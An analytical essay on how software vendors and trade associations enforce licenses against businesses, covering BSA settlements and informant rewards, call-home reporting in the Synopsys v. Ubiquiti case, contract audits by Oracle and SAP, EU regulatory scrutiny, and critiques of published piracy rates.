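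On those terms, a firm that cared only about money would have bought its licenses up front only if it thought it had at least a 50% chance of being caught. At a 10% chance, copying would have cost it $6,000 on average, compared with $30,000 for buying. These figures leave out legal fees, lost working time and embarrassment, but they suggest that the penalty alone was a weak deterrent.

Penalties later rose. By early 2008 the typical payment to SIIA was about triple the retail price, according to Barrett. For the firm in the example, that would be $90,000, or $120,000 in total if it also bought the licenses. Buying licenses from the start would then be cheaper if the chance of detection was above one in four, rather than one in two.

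The initial demand could be higher still. Scott & Scott's *Avoid Overpaying for Software Settlements* (2020), a guide from Rob Scott's law firm, lists the ways the associations' lawyers inflated it:

- They tripled the retail price, on the ground that the infringement was willful.
- They charged separately for each program in a suite, though the vendor sold the suite as one product.
- They used outdated prices, such as $139.99 for a Microsoft Office program that had fallen to $109.99.
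- They added their own legal fees, in some cases as much as $25,000.

The guide is advertising for a firm that negotiates such demands down, but its legal objections have some merit. Copyright law doesn't provide for tripling damages. It remains unclear whether the associations could charge separately for the parts of a suite, because a New York lawsuit over the question, involving SIIA and Adobe, settled before the court ruled. But a court that found willful infringement could award statutory damages well above triple the price, so the associations could argue that even an inflated demand was a discount.

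Firms often paid less than the first demand. In 2007 BSA asked Michael Gaertner, who ran a ten-person architectural firm in Galveston, Texas, for $67,000, most of a year's profit. "It just scared the hell out of me," he told the Associated Press, whose investigation Redmond Channel Partner published as *Software Piracy Fight Makes Enemies* (2007). The settlement cost him $40,000, according to Newser's *Small Businesses Targeted for Software Violations* (2007).

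The firm also had to promise to delete its unlicensed copies, buy the licenses it needed and manage its software better. General Counsel News' *Key Provisions in Software Settlement Agreements* adds that the associations sometimes asked for the right to inspect the firm's premises later, even when its licenses gave them no such right.

The last issue in a settlement was publicity. BSA announced settlements in press releases, sometimes in batches. On what it called "$2 Million Tuesday," it publicized settlements with 25 companies for more than $2.2 million, according to Sprague and Fish. Blank said BSA hoped the news of another batch, of 19 companies, would prompt other businesses to review their software (Mark, 2006, *BSA Collects $2M For Pirate Offenses*). A firm could keep its name out of the news, but it had to pay extra for the confidentiality clause, according to Scott & Scott. BSA's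 *Record Period of Settlements Underscores Persistent Software Piracy Problem in the U.S* (2012) announced eight settlements of $120,000 to $625,000. It named six of the firms, including an online seller of Halloween costumes, and described the other two only as a major defense contractor and a network of car dealerships.

### Paying for tips

In the fall of 2005, BSA started offering rewards of up to $200,000 for tips. It made the first payments in 2006, when three people shared $15,500 for reporting their former employers (InternetNews, *BSA Awards Software Piracy Bounties*). The program had brought in more than 2,000 tips by then. In July 2007, BSA raised the maximum reward to $1 million for reports made between July and October (Qualters 2007, *Anti-Piracy Program Offers $1M Bounty To Whistleblowers*).

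Actual rewards were far below these maximums. SIIA also advertised up to $1 million, but by January 2008 it had paid $39,500 to 14 people, an average of about $2,800. Under the terms on BSA's reporting site as of July 2026, a settlement of $15,000 to $100,000 can earn the informant up to $5,000, and only a settlement above $15 million can earn $1 million. All of BSA's settlements with North American companies in 2006 totaled $13 million, so the top reward is best understood as advertising.

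The program covers only workplaces in the United States and Canada, and the informant must be in the United States. BSA decides whether to pay and how much. The technician in the example could get up to $5,000 from a $30,000 penalty, but nothing if BSA, a vendor or the firm filed a lawsuit. BSA might then reimburse his time and expenses, but the sum could not depend on his testimony or on who won. These rules protect the case from the accusation that BSA bought a witness, and they also mean that the informant, like the firm, does better if the case settles.

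Scott's main complaint about the rewards was that they attract people with a grudge. By 2016 he had handled more than 250 BSA cases, and he told TorrentFreak that they typically began with a disgruntled current or former employee, often one who wanted the reward. One of his examples was Fuzzy's Radiator, a Texas car repair company that received a letter soon after its in-house computer specialist left. The company froze salaries and put off buying equipment before settling for a fraction of the amount demanded.

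BSA never denied that its informants were often unhappy, and its own radio advertisements relied on it. It argued that they were telling the truth about something illegal and that, as Blank put it, reporting piracy "is the right thing to do." One of the first three recipients said that managers had ignored a warning because they didn't expect to be caught. A grudge doesn't make a tip false, and Scott himself accepted that vendors were entitled to protect their work.

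A more serious worry is that a technician might secretly install unlicensed copies, leave the firm, and then report it. BSA's terms deny a reward to anyone who installed the software, unless a supervisor ordered it. But BSA can waive its requirements, and it keeps informants' names confidential unless they agree to disclosure or the law requires it, so an accused firm would have trouble finding out whether BSA had applied the rule.

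### How much money changed hands

The associations' settlement totals are scattered over different periods and regions, and nearly all come from the associations themselves.

| Period | Association | Settlements | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 to July 2001 | BSA, North America | about $70 million | eWeek |
| 2004 (Wasch's forecast) | SIIA | about $1.2 million | Computer History Museum |
| Fall 2005 to July 2007 | BSA | $22 million | Qualters |
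| 2006 | BSA, North America | $13 million | Redmond Channel Partner |

BSA averaged about $8 million a year in the first of these periods, so its collections had risen by 2006. SIIA's collections had fallen since the early 1990s. Wasch said in 2004 that it was handling more cases than ever, about 200, but collecting less from each. Big American companies had largely licensed their software, and the reports he still got about them involved things like a graphics department with a few unlicensed copies of Adobe programs.

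The Associated Press found that almost 90 percent of the $13 million BSA collected in 2006 came from small businesses. Critics saw this as picking on the weak. Dark Reading's *Software Anti-Piracy Efforts Target Small Business* quoted the AP's explanation that small firms had fewer technical, organizational and legal resources to keep out of trouble. BSA's Kruger had similarly said in ABA Journal's *Computer Cops on the Case* that companies with fewer than 12 employees had no computer staff, so nobody was responsible for licenses. If Kruger and Wasch were right, BSA collected from small firms because they had most of the unlicensed software. The settlement figures can't confirm this, since they don't show how much unlicensed software large firms still had, or how often BSA declined to pursue them.

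BSA relied more on courts in Europe. Out-Law's *BSA wins €4 million in unlicensed software fines*, an undated report from a law firm's news service, gives BSA's figures for one year in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Courts authorized 1,372 raids, BSA started 1,203 legal actions, and firms paid almost €4 million, in amounts from €10,000 to almost €300,000. If €10,000 was the smallest payment, at most about 400 firms paid, so most of the raids did not lead to a payment that year. An unnamed global media company paid much more, £1.7 million, after police raids, which was then a BSA record, according to Out-Law's *BSA agrees record £1.7 million settlement with unnamed company*.

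BSA now emphasizes sales more than penalties. In April 2024, BSA's *Compliance Solutions* claimed to have generated more than $400 million in sales for member companies since 2010. That is a little under $30 million a year, compared with the nearly $46 billion a year that BSA says the industry loses to unlicensed software. BSA doesn't say how it decided which sales resulted from its efforts, and some of these customers might have bought the software anyway.

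### BSA's enforcement in 2026

The process still starts with a tip. BSA's *End-User Enforcement*, as of July 2026, describes online advertising aimed at people who know of unlicensed software at a company. BSA reviews the reports and passes them to its members, who vote on whether to go ahead before BSA takes legal action. BSA claims more than 3,000 enforcement actions a year in over 30 countries, with help from more than 100 law firms and other partners. In November 2025, the BSA compliance site put the number in the Americas at over 2,000 a year.

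BSA's *Strong Enforcement Result for Member in Spain* describes a recent case in which an engineering company underwent a civil inspection after an anonymous informant responded to BSA's online advertising, and bought about $120,000 of software as part of the settlement.

### Software that reports on its users

A tip requires an insider who knows about the copying and has a reason to report it. Some vendors of expensive engineering software no longer depend on tips, because their programs report unlicensed use automatically.

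Synopsys, which sells software for designing computer chips, used this method against Ubiquiti, a maker of networking equipment that designs some of its own chips. According to the court orders in *Synopsys, Inc. v. Ubiquiti Networks, Inc. et al* (2018), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Ubiquiti gained access to the software in 2013 to decide whether to license it. Synopsys alleged that from February 2014 Ubiquiti ran the programs with counterfeit license keys. It said that a program running on such a key sends back the computer's network address, its hardware identifier and the name of the server, and that this "call-home" data showed more than 39,000 uses.

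An agent for Synopsys emailed Ubiquiti's chief executive in May 2016 to ask for payment, much as BSA's lawyers asked firms for payment after a tip. Synopsys sued in February 2017 after they failed to settle. It mainly claimed that Ubiquiti had circumvented the license check, which section 1201 forbids.

Ubiquiti called the reporting feature spyware. It and an affiliate filed counterclaims accusing Synopsys of hiding the feature, breaching their confidentiality agreement and, in the affiliate's case, breaking computer abuse laws. They also alleged that Synopsys had waited two and a half years before contacting them to let unpaid license fees build up. Synopsys answered that anyone who downloaded the software had to click through a notice saying that the software reported piracy, but the defendants disputed that anyone had agreed to it. In March 2018 the U.S. District Court for the Northern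 District of California dismissed the affiliate's counterclaims and called the defendants' theory of fraud implausible. It refused to let Ubiquiti add similar claims, but allowed it to try again.

The data's weakness was that it identified computers rather than people. Ubiquiti had installed the software on servers in Taiwan, and staff elsewhere could log in remotely. Only 626 of the roughly 39,000 reports came from a network address in the United States, and Ubiquiti argued that American law didn't apply to the rest. Synopsys replied that if an employee in the United States logged in to a Taiwanese server, the report would show a Taiwanese address. In January 2018 a magistrate judge ruled that Synopsys could seek evidence from the Taiwanese computers. She reasoned that a person who types commands in the United States may be circumventing the license check there, even if the software runs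 abroad. She didn't decide whether Ubiquiti was liable.

The reports also gave Synopsys its own record, which Ubiquiti couldn't erase. In October 2018, Synopsys accused Ubiquiti of destroying tens of thousands of relevant files, and Ubiquiti replied that the loss was unintentional, according to Law360's *Synopsys, Inc. v. Ubiquiti Networks, Inc. et al*. An under-licensed firm might get away with deleting files before a self-audit if the vendor had no such record.

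Like almost all of the associations' cases, this one ended without a trial. On January 24, 2019, at the parties' joint request, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California permanently dismissed all the claims and entered an agreed judgment and a permanent injunction between Synopsys and the two Ubiquiti companies. Each side paid its own costs. The dismissal order doesn't mention any payment, so the public can't tell from it how much money, if any, Synopsys received over the 39,000 reports.

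Other vendors have brought similar cases. In 2019 Synopsys accused AzurEngine of more than 15,000 unlicensed uses. AzurEngine said a Chinese business partner had led it to believe its access was valid, according to the U.S. District Court hearing the case. Synopsys's rival Cadence sued a Chinese maker of robot vacuum cleaners after Cadence's reporting feature detected more than 200,000 alleged uses of cracked copies, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Extraterritorial Application of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*.

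Software features that report unlicensed use to the vendor are useful against firms that have no unhappy employee in touch with BSA and perhaps no office in the United States. They work only if the program can reach the vendor, so a copy on a machine cut off from the internet would go unreported unless someone at the firm spoke up.

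## How do vendors audit their own customers, and is it policing or selling?

Vendors of large business systems usually include an audit clause in their licenses, so they don't have to wait for a tip or an automatic report of unlicensed use. They also rely less on the threat of a copyright suit than BSA did when it asked firms to audit themselves.

The audit clause binds only firms that signed a contract, so vendors can audit only their own customers. Critics call these audits a sales tool. Vendors answer that they have no other way to find out what a customer owes.

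### From the letter to the purchase

An audit starts with a letter. Oracle, which sells databases to most large companies, has long used a standard clause that gives the customer 45 days' notice and requires it to cooperate. The audit must not unreasonably interfere with the customer's business. Large customers negotiate changes. The confectionery company Mars agreed to a clause that allowed one audit a year and applied its usual discount to the bill for any shortfall, according to Mondaq's *More Analysis of the Mars vs Oracle Case*.

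The vendor, or an accounting firm working for it, then asks the customer to run a measurement script on its servers and send back the results. A database script typically records each machine's processor count, the edition of the program it runs, and which optional features someone has switched on. Oracle's optional features often come with the database, and an administrator can start using one without entering a key, so a firm can owe money for a feature that nobody decided to buy. SAP, which sells accounting, inventory and payroll software, supplies a tool that counts user accounts by category.

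The auditors compare the results with the contract and send a report of the shortfall, usually priced at list, plus back payments for the support the customer would have bought with the licenses. The customer then disputes the count, and may find that the script included retired servers or people who had left the company.

Whatever remains of the claim goes to the vendor's sales staff, who usually settle it through a new purchase rather than a payment for past use. The customer buys more licenses or subscribes to the vendor's online service, and the vendor drops the claim. The customer gets something for its money and avoids a lawsuit, while the vendor makes a sale and keeps the account. Nobody has to establish whether the original claim was correct. These deals are normally confidential, so outsiders can't compare the first report with the final price.

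### How a shortfall appears without any copying

Whether a customer has too few licenses depends on what the license counts. Suppose a manufacturer runs one database in a virtual machine, software that behaves like a separate computer so that several can share one physical server. The virtual machine uses 8 processor cores. Its server has 32 and is one of ten identical servers linked so that virtual machines can move among them. Each license covers two cores and has a list price of $40,000. The manufacturer has bought four licenses for $160,000, enough for the 8 cores it uses.

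| What the vendor counts | Cores | Licenses needed | Shortfall | List price of shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cores assigned to the virtual machine | 8 | 4 | 0 | $0 |
| All cores in the server it runs on | 32 | 16 | 12 | $480,000 |
| All cores in the ten linked servers | 320 | 160 | 156 | $6.24 million |

The firm has one copy of the database in every row. If support costs 22 percent of the license price each year, support fees in the last row add about $1.4 million for every year the auditors go back.

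Oracle has argued for the last row. Its contracts count the processors on which its programs are "installed and/or running," and in the Mars dispute an Oracle representative said the database was installed on every processor where it was available for use. Mondaq's *VMware Virtualization and the Oracle Audit* objects that this charges customers for machines on which they might someday run the program. Oracle's argument rests on how easily the database moves between servers. VMware, the leading maker of virtualization software, lets customers shift a running virtual machine from one server to another without stopping it, so a firm could license a small server and use a big one at busy times.

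A customer's Oracle license bill can also double if the customer moves its database to Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud rather than Oracle's own, because Oracle has not applied its usual processor discount on those clouds since 2017, according to *L’Europe examine les licences d’Oracle sur fond de bataille autour du cloud* (2026), a report by the French technology site Clubic.

Some vendors charge by headcount. In January 2023 Oracle began pricing its Java subscription, which covers tools for writing and running Java programs, by a company's total number of employees. If the manufacturer has 2,000 employees and 30 of them use Oracle's Java, it pays for all 2,000. The research firm Gartner estimated that this would cost two to five times as much as the earlier model, according to ServerNews' *Разобравшись с SAP, Еврокомиссия готова взять за расследование лицензирования Oracle Java*,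 a Russian news report. A customer whose use of Java hadn't changed could therefore have too few licenses once it moved to the new terms.

A license for named users raises a different problem when other programs connect to the software. If the manufacturer builds a website that looks up stock in its licensed business system for 500 dealers, the vendor may count one extra user (the website) or 500 (the dealers).

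### How common audits are, and what they cost

The best-known recent figures come from Flexera, which sells license-tracking software and help with responding to audits, and so benefits if companies worry about audits. Its annual *State of ITAM Report* (2026) is based on an early 2026 survey of 512 people who manage company software and hardware. Flexera recruited them through an independent panel, so they were not simply its own customers.

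Forty-eight percent of respondents said that their organization had been through an audit in the past year or had received notice of one. Forty-four percent said it had spent more than $1 million on vendor audits over three years. In a post on the results, Flexera (2026) reported that 21 percent put the figure at $1 million to $2 million, 16 percent put it at no more than $100,000, and 14 percent didn't know.

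More than half of the respondents worked for organizations with over 10,000 employees, so the 48 percent is weak evidence about the kind of ten-person architectural firm that received BSA's letters. The spending question also doesn't separate licenses bought to close an audit from consultants' fees and staff time. Some of the million dollars may be ordinary software spending that an audit brought forward.

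Even so, contract audits seem to involve far more money than the trade associations' campaigns did. If 44 percent of 512 organizations each spent at least $1 million, they spent at least $225 million over three years, or $75 million a year. BSA collected $13 million from all of North America in 2006.

Flexera's evidence that audits are growing is weaker than its evidence of their scale. In a post, Flexera says that audits are becoming more frequent and more expensive. But the share of respondents spending over $1 million on audits has stayed flat for three reports, according to its press release *Only 31% of Organizations Have Visibility into AI Software as Spend Surges* (2026), and fewer respondents than the year before reported the very largest sums. The mix of vendors did change. Among audited organizations, 64 percent reported an audit by Microsoft and 50 percent one by Oracle, both up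 14 points from a year earlier.

### The vendors' case

A vendor can't see how its software is used on a customer's own machines. Oracle's customers can install its database without a license key, so no key check stops them from installing more copies. Oracle relies on an audit clause instead. The customer avoids the risk that a faulty license check will shut down its payroll or factory, and in exchange the vendor can ask for a count of installations. AI developers could propose a similar exchange for model weights on a customer's servers.

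Customers often don't know how much of a vendor's software they use. Only 36 percent of Flexera's survey respondents said they had complete visibility into their organization's hardware and software, and Flexera attributes most audit risk to poor record-keeping rather than deliberate cheating. A vendor has no reason to trust an unaudited renewal order from a customer that can't say how much it uses.

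VMware's suit against Siemens, the German engineering group, suggests how large the gap can be. VMware sued in a Delaware federal court in March 2025, alleging that Siemens, while asking for another year of support, had sent a list of its VMware products that included many copies VMware had no record of selling. According to the complaint, Siemens later replaced the list with one that matched VMware's records and didn't explain the difference. Siemens asked the court to send the dispute to Germany. If VMware is right, it learned about widespread unpaid use at one of its biggest customers only because the customer wanted support. But the list may have been wrong, or VMware's sales records may have been incomplete.

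A vendor's right to check use supports counting the copies a customer runs, but not every method of counting. For example, it doesn't settle whether a server that has never run the program should be counted, and the best-documented disputes have been about questions of that kind.

### Mars refuses to count servers without Oracle software

Mars sued Oracle in San Francisco in 2015. Computer Weekly's *Mars court filings reveal extent of Oracle licence probe* reported from the court papers that Mars had given Oracle 233,089 pages of documents between May 13 and September 2 of that year, more than 2,000 pages a day.

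On August 21 Oracle told Mars that for the audit it needed to know how many servers ran VMware, since the database could move among them. Mars replied that its contract let Oracle audit its use of Oracle software, and that servers without Oracle software were not evidence of that use. Oracle declared that Mars had breached the agreement by delaying unreasonably and threatened to terminate the license in 30 days. For a company that runs its business on the database, termination would probably cost far more than the licenses.

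According to the filings, Oracle also defined a user broadly. Mars had a license for Agile, an Oracle program that manages product designs, and Oracle argued that using records created in Agile counted as using Agile. By that definition, an employee who opened a spreadsheet of data exported from Agile would need a license.

On December 16, 2015, the companies agreed to drop the case and settled on unpublished terms. No court decided whether "installed and/or running" covers a server on which the software could run. Dave Welch, an executive at House of Brick Technologies, which advises Oracle's customers, said that Oracle appeared to want more money from customers using VMware without letting a court evaluate its argument. He has a commercial interest in customers resisting Oracle. His reading fits the outcome, since Oracle could still use the untested clause in its next audit, but a cautious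 vendor with a good argument might also have settled to avoid losing a large customer and the expense of a trial.

The uncertainty had already affected companies that no one was auditing. Computer Weekly reported that many had avoided the risk by running Oracle's software only on dedicated physical machines. They gave up a cheaper and perhaps lawful way of running their computers for fear of what an auditor might count.

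### Diageo's customers become SAP's users

In *SAP v. Diageo*, a court decided what counted under a software license. Diageo, the maker of Guinness and Johnnie Walker, had used SAP's business software since 2004. By November 2015 it had paid between £50 million and £61 million in license and maintenance fees, according to *SAP v Diageo and Limits on Licences* (2017), an article from SCL, a society for technology lawyers. Diageo paid mainly by the number of named users. For SAP PI, a program that passes messages between SAP's software and other systems, it paid by message volume, according to Mondaq's *Indirect Software Licensing*.

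Diageo later built two systems on another vendor's platform, Salesforce. Its sales representatives used Gen2, and pubs and shops used Connect to place orders online that they had previously phoned in to a call center. Both systems exchanged data with the SAP software through SAP PI, and Diageo believed its fee for SAP PI covered the connection.

SAP disagreed, and in October 2015 it sued for £54.5 million in license fees, plus interest and back support. That was about as much as Diageo had paid in the previous eleven years. SAP argued that all 5,800 customers reached through the new systems needed named-user licenses, according to Computer Weekly's *High Court rules for SAP against Diageo in indirect licensing case*.

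In February 2017 the High Court in London ruled that the connection was indirect use of the SAP software and that the message fee didn't cover it. According to a note by the law firm Hunton & Williams, *Heightened Audit Risk for Users of mySAP ERP and Other SAP Products* (2017), the main test was whether the new systems could do their work without interacting with SAP's program. The judge rejected part of SAP's argument about the users and left the amount owed for a later trial.

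The ruling gives vendors solid support in one respect, because the license did charge for indirect use and Diageo had signed it. A vendor that prices by user would also lose much of its income if customers could connect any number of people through one account. But Diageo had copied nothing, and its representatives and customers were still placing orders for the same drinks. SAP seems to have accepted that the rule suited modern systems badly. In 2018 it began offering to charge for such connections by the number of documents they create, such as orders and invoices, rather than by the number of users.

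### When the audit serves another purpose

The Mars and Diageo cases concerned the size of a bill. Two others concerned the vendor's motive.

In August 2018 a pension fund sued Oracle and its executives on behalf of Oracle's shareholders. It alleged that Oracle had inflated the growth of its cloud business by auditing customers and then offering to reduce the penalties if they signed up for cloud subscriptions, which some of them neither wanted nor used. The complaint, which relied partly on unnamed former employees, said staff called the method "Audit, Bargain, Close." A judge dismissed an early version, then let a narrower one go ahead in 2021. Oracle settled the next year for $17.5 million without admitting wrongdoing.

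The shareholders alleged that Oracle had misled them about the quality of its sales, so even a verdict would not have decided whether the audits were fair to customers. Their allegation suggests a way to tell policing from selling. A vendor that wants payment for unlicensed use should want the customer to buy the licenses it lacks. If the vendor drops the claim because the customer bought an unrelated product, either the claim was doubtful or the vendor valued the other sale more.

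A Massachusetts court found that a vendor had abused an audit. Revvity, a life sciences company, had long resold Spotfire, a data analysis program owned by Cloud Software Group, and paid royalties on its sales. Cloud audited those royalties and moved to end the partnership. In February 2025 Revvity announced that the state's Superior Court would permanently enforce its rights to the software, replacing a temporary order from April 2024. On September 29, 2026, an appeals court upheld the finding that Cloud had used a "sham audit" to justify the termination and poach Revvity's customers, according to *Cloud Fails To Upend Revvity's $4.5M Fee, Contract Win* (Manganis, 2026).

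Cloud had argued that the contract plainly supported it. According to Citizen Portal's *Appeals court hears software-royalty fight*, a machine-written summary of the hearing, Cloud's lawyer told the appeals court that Revvity lowered its royalties by combining products on an invoice without creating a genuine bundle, and pointed to an audit by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. Evidently, neither the outside accountant nor the negotiated clause persuaded the courts that the audit was sincere.

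The Revvity case is an imperfect guide to ordinary audits because Revvity was a reseller, and Cloud stood to gain by removing it and selling directly to Revvity's customers. Oracle had no such reason to end its contract with Mars. Still, the ruling means that, at least in Massachusetts, a vendor with a written right to audit can lose in court over how it used that right.

### European regulators ask about fees, not audits

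The European Commission has gone further with SAP than with Oracle, but its SAP case was about maintenance. In September 2025 it opened an investigation into how SAP charged for maintaining software on customers' own servers. Its preliminary view was that SAP kept customers from ending support for licenses they didn't use and charged them heavily if they left its support service and came back. Slaughter and May's *European Commission accepts commitments from SAP* (2026) reports that on July 9, 2026, the Commission accepted SAP's promises to change. The promises bind SAP worldwide for ten years and are listed in the European Commission's *Commission accepts binding commitments by SAP to address competition concerns*. Because SAP settled, the Commission made no final finding that the company had broken the law.

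Those maintenance rules matter to a customer that closed an audit by buying licenses it didn't need, because the support fees recur every year. The commitments mention audits directly in one place, about customers with single-metric contracts, such as those priced by number of employees. If an audit shows that such a customer uses less than it pays for, SAP will cut the base for its maintenance fee by up to 20 percent a year (SAP, 2026). SAP offers these contracts only when the fees exceed €500,000.

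By September 2026 the Commission was asking other companies about Oracle's licensing practices but had opened no formal investigation, according to CNA's *Oracle licensing practices on EU antitrust regulator's radar, source says*. The questions reportedly concern terms that discourage customers from moving to competitors. CISPE, a trade group of European cloud companies that compete with Oracle for those customers, has complained that Oracle charges for every machine that could run its software, the practice Mars resisted. The Commission may still drop the matter.

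### What an audit deters

All the audited companies in these disputes had a contract with the vendor. Mars and Diageo were large, paying customers who disagreed with their vendors about the meaning of "use," and Revvity's dispute was over royalties. A company that runs a cracked copy without a contract has no audit clause to obey. The number of audits and the revenue from them are therefore poor measures of piracy, since both can rise when a vendor adopts a stricter way of counting, even if nobody copies anything.

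Audits can still keep customers from installing more than they bought, because a large customer stands a good chance of being audited. Among Flexera's European respondents, 62 percent had been audited by Microsoft in the past three years, 43 percent by SAP and 36 percent by Oracle. If a customer normally gets half off the list price and the vendor bills missing licenses at list price after an audit, the customer pays double for anything it left out. The break-even chance of being caught is then 50 percent, as it was under SPA's old terms. By these figures, a European customer's chance of being caught would be above 50 percent with Microsoft but not with Oracle.

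The clause that Mars negotiated weakens this incentive. If the vendor bills the shortfall at the usual discount, a customer that waits for the audit pays no more for its licenses than one that bought them on time, though it may owe back support and risk a breach notice. The high prices that critics object to thus help make audits a deterrent, but they also make a mistaken or inflated count more useful to a salesperson.

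This kind of deterrence works only if the customer can tell in advance what it owes. The manufacturer with one database could easily avoid installing an unpaid second copy. But it could sensibly protect itself against the $6.24 million claim only if it knew that the vendor would count all ten servers. Its cheapest protection would then be to move the database to a separate machine or switch vendors.

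## Did audits and lawsuits reduce piracy by businesses?

Audits and lawsuits probably got some American companies to buy licenses they would not otherwise have bought, but nobody has measured how many. Trade associations' published piracy rates fell, but those rates combined homes with offices and depended on an assumption about how much software a computer should have. Several other changes were also giving firms reasons to pay at the time.

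### What would have to be measured

To judge whether enforcement reduced piracy, we need to know what share of the software at established firms nobody has paid for, and how much larger that share would have been without enforcement. Estimating the second figure requires a comparison. For example, after BSA's mass mailing to businesses in five cities in July 2001, vendors could have compared their license sales there over the next year with sales in similar cities that got no letters. The studies described below took other approaches.

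A falling piracy rate is weaker evidence because it doesn't identify the cause. BSA announced that the world rate had dropped from 49 percent in 1994 to 39 percent in 2002, and CITP Blog's *Software Infringement Rate Decreasing* commented that the software industry "must be doing something right." The drop could have come from selling programs already installed on new computers rather than from audits and lawsuits.

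The BSA series also has no figure for the period before enforcement began, because it starts in 1994, six years after the Hertz audit.

### How the rates were calculated

SPA and BSA estimated how many programs were in use, subtracted the number sold, and treated the rest as pirated. Wasch, who helped design SPA's method, told the Computer History Museum workshop that surveys of law-abiding American companies had found about five applications on each PC. SPA assumed that Western Europeans used about as much software as Americans, and it assumed 2.5 applications per PC in poorer countries. SPA's members supplied the sales figures.

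Suppose a country has 10 million computers and vendors have sold 40 million programs for them. The piracy rate then depends on how many programs the association expects to find on each machine:

| Expected programs per computer | Programs expected | Programs sold | Piracy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 million | 40 million | 0% |
| 4.5 | 45 million | 40 million | 11% |
| 5 | 50 million | 40 million | 20% |
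| 6 | 60 million | 40 million | 33% |

Every row uses the same software sales and number of computers. If the norm is five programs per computer, an office whose staff need only a word processor and a spreadsheet, and have paid for both, would appear to have pirated 60 percent of its software.

The norm matters much less where almost nobody pays for software. Wasch's example was Italy in 1990, where sales were a million PCs and 300,000 programs. A norm of five programs per PC gives a piracy rate of 94 percent, and a norm of 2.5 gives 88 percent. The method can therefore show that Italy had a serious problem, but it is least reliable in a country like the United States, where most software is licensed.

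For its study of 2003, BSA hired the market research firm IDC, which refined the method. According to BSA's *Methodology*, IDC surveys computer users to find out how many programs they installed during the year, and multiplies that by the number of PCs that received software. It then divides the software industry's revenue in the country by an average price to estimate how many programs people acquired legally. The piracy rate is therefore also sensitive to the average price. In the example, revenue of $4 billion and an average price of $100 would give the 40 million legal programs. If the true average price were $90, there would be 44 million, and the rate would drop from 20 percent to 11 percent.

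### The published rates

The world piracy rate fell from 49 percent in 1994 to 36 percent in 1999, then rose to 40 percent in 2001, according to Mail & Guardian's *Software piracy seen declining last year* (2003). The table gives later figures for the world and the United States. The 2002 figures come from Datamation's *U.S. Leads Worldwide Software Piracy Decline*, the 2003 figures from Redmond Channel Partner (2004), and the rest from BSA's *Software Management* (2018), the edition still on the survey's website.

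| Year | World | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 (earlier method, business programs) | 39% | 23% |
| 2003 (IDC, all PC software) | 36% | 22% |
| 2011 | 42% | 19% |
| 2013 | 43% | 18% |
| 2015 | 39% | 17% |
| 2017 | 37% | 15% |

BSA's president, Robert Holleyman, credited the fall in piracy up to 2002 to education programs and work with governments on copyright law. The American rate kept falling under both methods, as it would if enforcement worked. But it fell by only about half a point a year after 2003, and an error of half a program in the norm could shift the estimate by nine points.

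The worldwide rate of unlicensed software is a poor guide to the effect of enforcement because it also depends on where people buy computers. In 2017, 61 percent of the software in emerging markets was unlicensed, and BSA said the worldwide rate would have fallen much further without those markets. BSA attributed about 60 percent of the drop between 2015 and 2017 to better compliance and some of the rest to declining PC sales.

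The estimates of lost revenue are even harder to interpret. SPA put American losses at $1.2 billion in 1991. BSA put them at $3.6 billion in 1994 and $1.96 billion in 2002, according to Accounting Today's *Software Piracy Declines, But Still Costs $13 billion-plus* (2003). Taken literally, these figures mean that losses tripled during the busiest years of SPA's campaign. The PC market was growing quickly and the estimates may not be comparable, so the rise isn't good evidence that audits failed. The later drop isn't good evidence that they worked, either.

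### Critics of the rates, and BSA's answers

The loss figures attracted the most criticism. In a 1997 BizWest column, *Software firms exaggerate costs of piracy worldwide*, the computer writer Peter Kent examined SPA's claim that piracy had cost $13.1 billion worldwide in 1995. SPA wrote on one page of its report that it had used wholesale prices and on another that it had used retail prices; it told Kent they were retail. Kent mainly objected that many people with pirated software would never have bought it, and he guessed that the true loss was a tenth of the published figure. He also admitted that he had first used a pirated copy of Microsoft Word and bought the program a few months later, so some piracy led to sales.

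*BSA Again Lies With Stats* (2010), a Techdirt opinion piece, claimed that an IDC researcher had admitted in 2004 that BSA was misrepresenting the results.

The most careful criticism of BSA's piracy rates is Png's *On the Reliability of Software Piracy Statistics*, which examined the national figures for 1997 to 2007. The average country's rate fell by 2.0 points a year until 2002, when BSA changed consultants, and by 1.1 points a year afterwards. The slowdown remained when Png looked only at countries covered throughout. The average published rate for 2007 was about 55 percent, but it would have been about 45 percent if the earlier trend had continued. The trend might have slowed anyway, but the change of method may explain much of that ten-point gap, so an eight-point fall in the American rate over 15 years is weak evidence that piracy declined.

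Png also found signs that IDC had used national income to estimate software use in countries it hadn't surveyed. Studies that use BSA's figures often conclude that poorer countries pirate more software. If IDC built income into the estimates, that finding may partly result from IDC's method.

In 2004, Holleyman defended BSA's change of method as "a logical evolution" that took account of local software makers and internet piracy, in an announcement carried by BSA's Australian counterpart (BSAA 2004). In 2011, BSA brought in two economists to help refine the method, and IDC began checking its average prices against information from analysts in 25 countries. BSA now reports the "commercial value" of unlicensed software instead of losses, using an average price below what stores charge. These changes are improvements, and the new term partly answers Kent's criticism. But the rate still combines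 home and business users, and IDC leaves out server software, the main focus of Oracle's audits.

### Does deterrence pay better than copy protection?

Gopal and Sanders (1997), in *Preventive and Deterrent Controls for Software Piracy*, compared in theory how a publisher's profits are affected by preventive controls, such as copy protection, and deterrent controls, such as SPA's audits and warnings. They concluded that preventive controls lower profits and deterrent controls can raise them. Their conference paper, Gopal and Sanders (1992), *The Effect of Preventive and Deterrent Software Piracy Strategies on Producer Profits*, sets out the reasoning.

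In the model, people form groups that buy one copy and share it. A bigger group lowers each member's share of the price but makes sharing more trouble, since the members have to get past the copy protection and manage without their own manuals and support. The group grows until the savings from adding another member are no longer worth the extra trouble to each member.

Suppose 1,600 people would use a program if it cost them nothing, and 20 of them give up for every dollar that it costs, counting trouble as well as money. Copy protection costs each member $1 of trouble for every person in the group. The publisher's best price turns out to be $400, and groups of 20 share each copy. Each user pays $20 and puts up with $20 of trouble. The table compares this with two ways of fighting back:

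| Publisher's approach | Best price | Users per copy | Copies sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak copy protection | $400 | 20 | 40 | $16,000 |
| Copy protection that doubles the trouble | $200 | 10 | 80 | $16,000 |
| Weak copy protection, plus warnings that halve groups at any given price | $256 | 8 | 100 | $25,600 |

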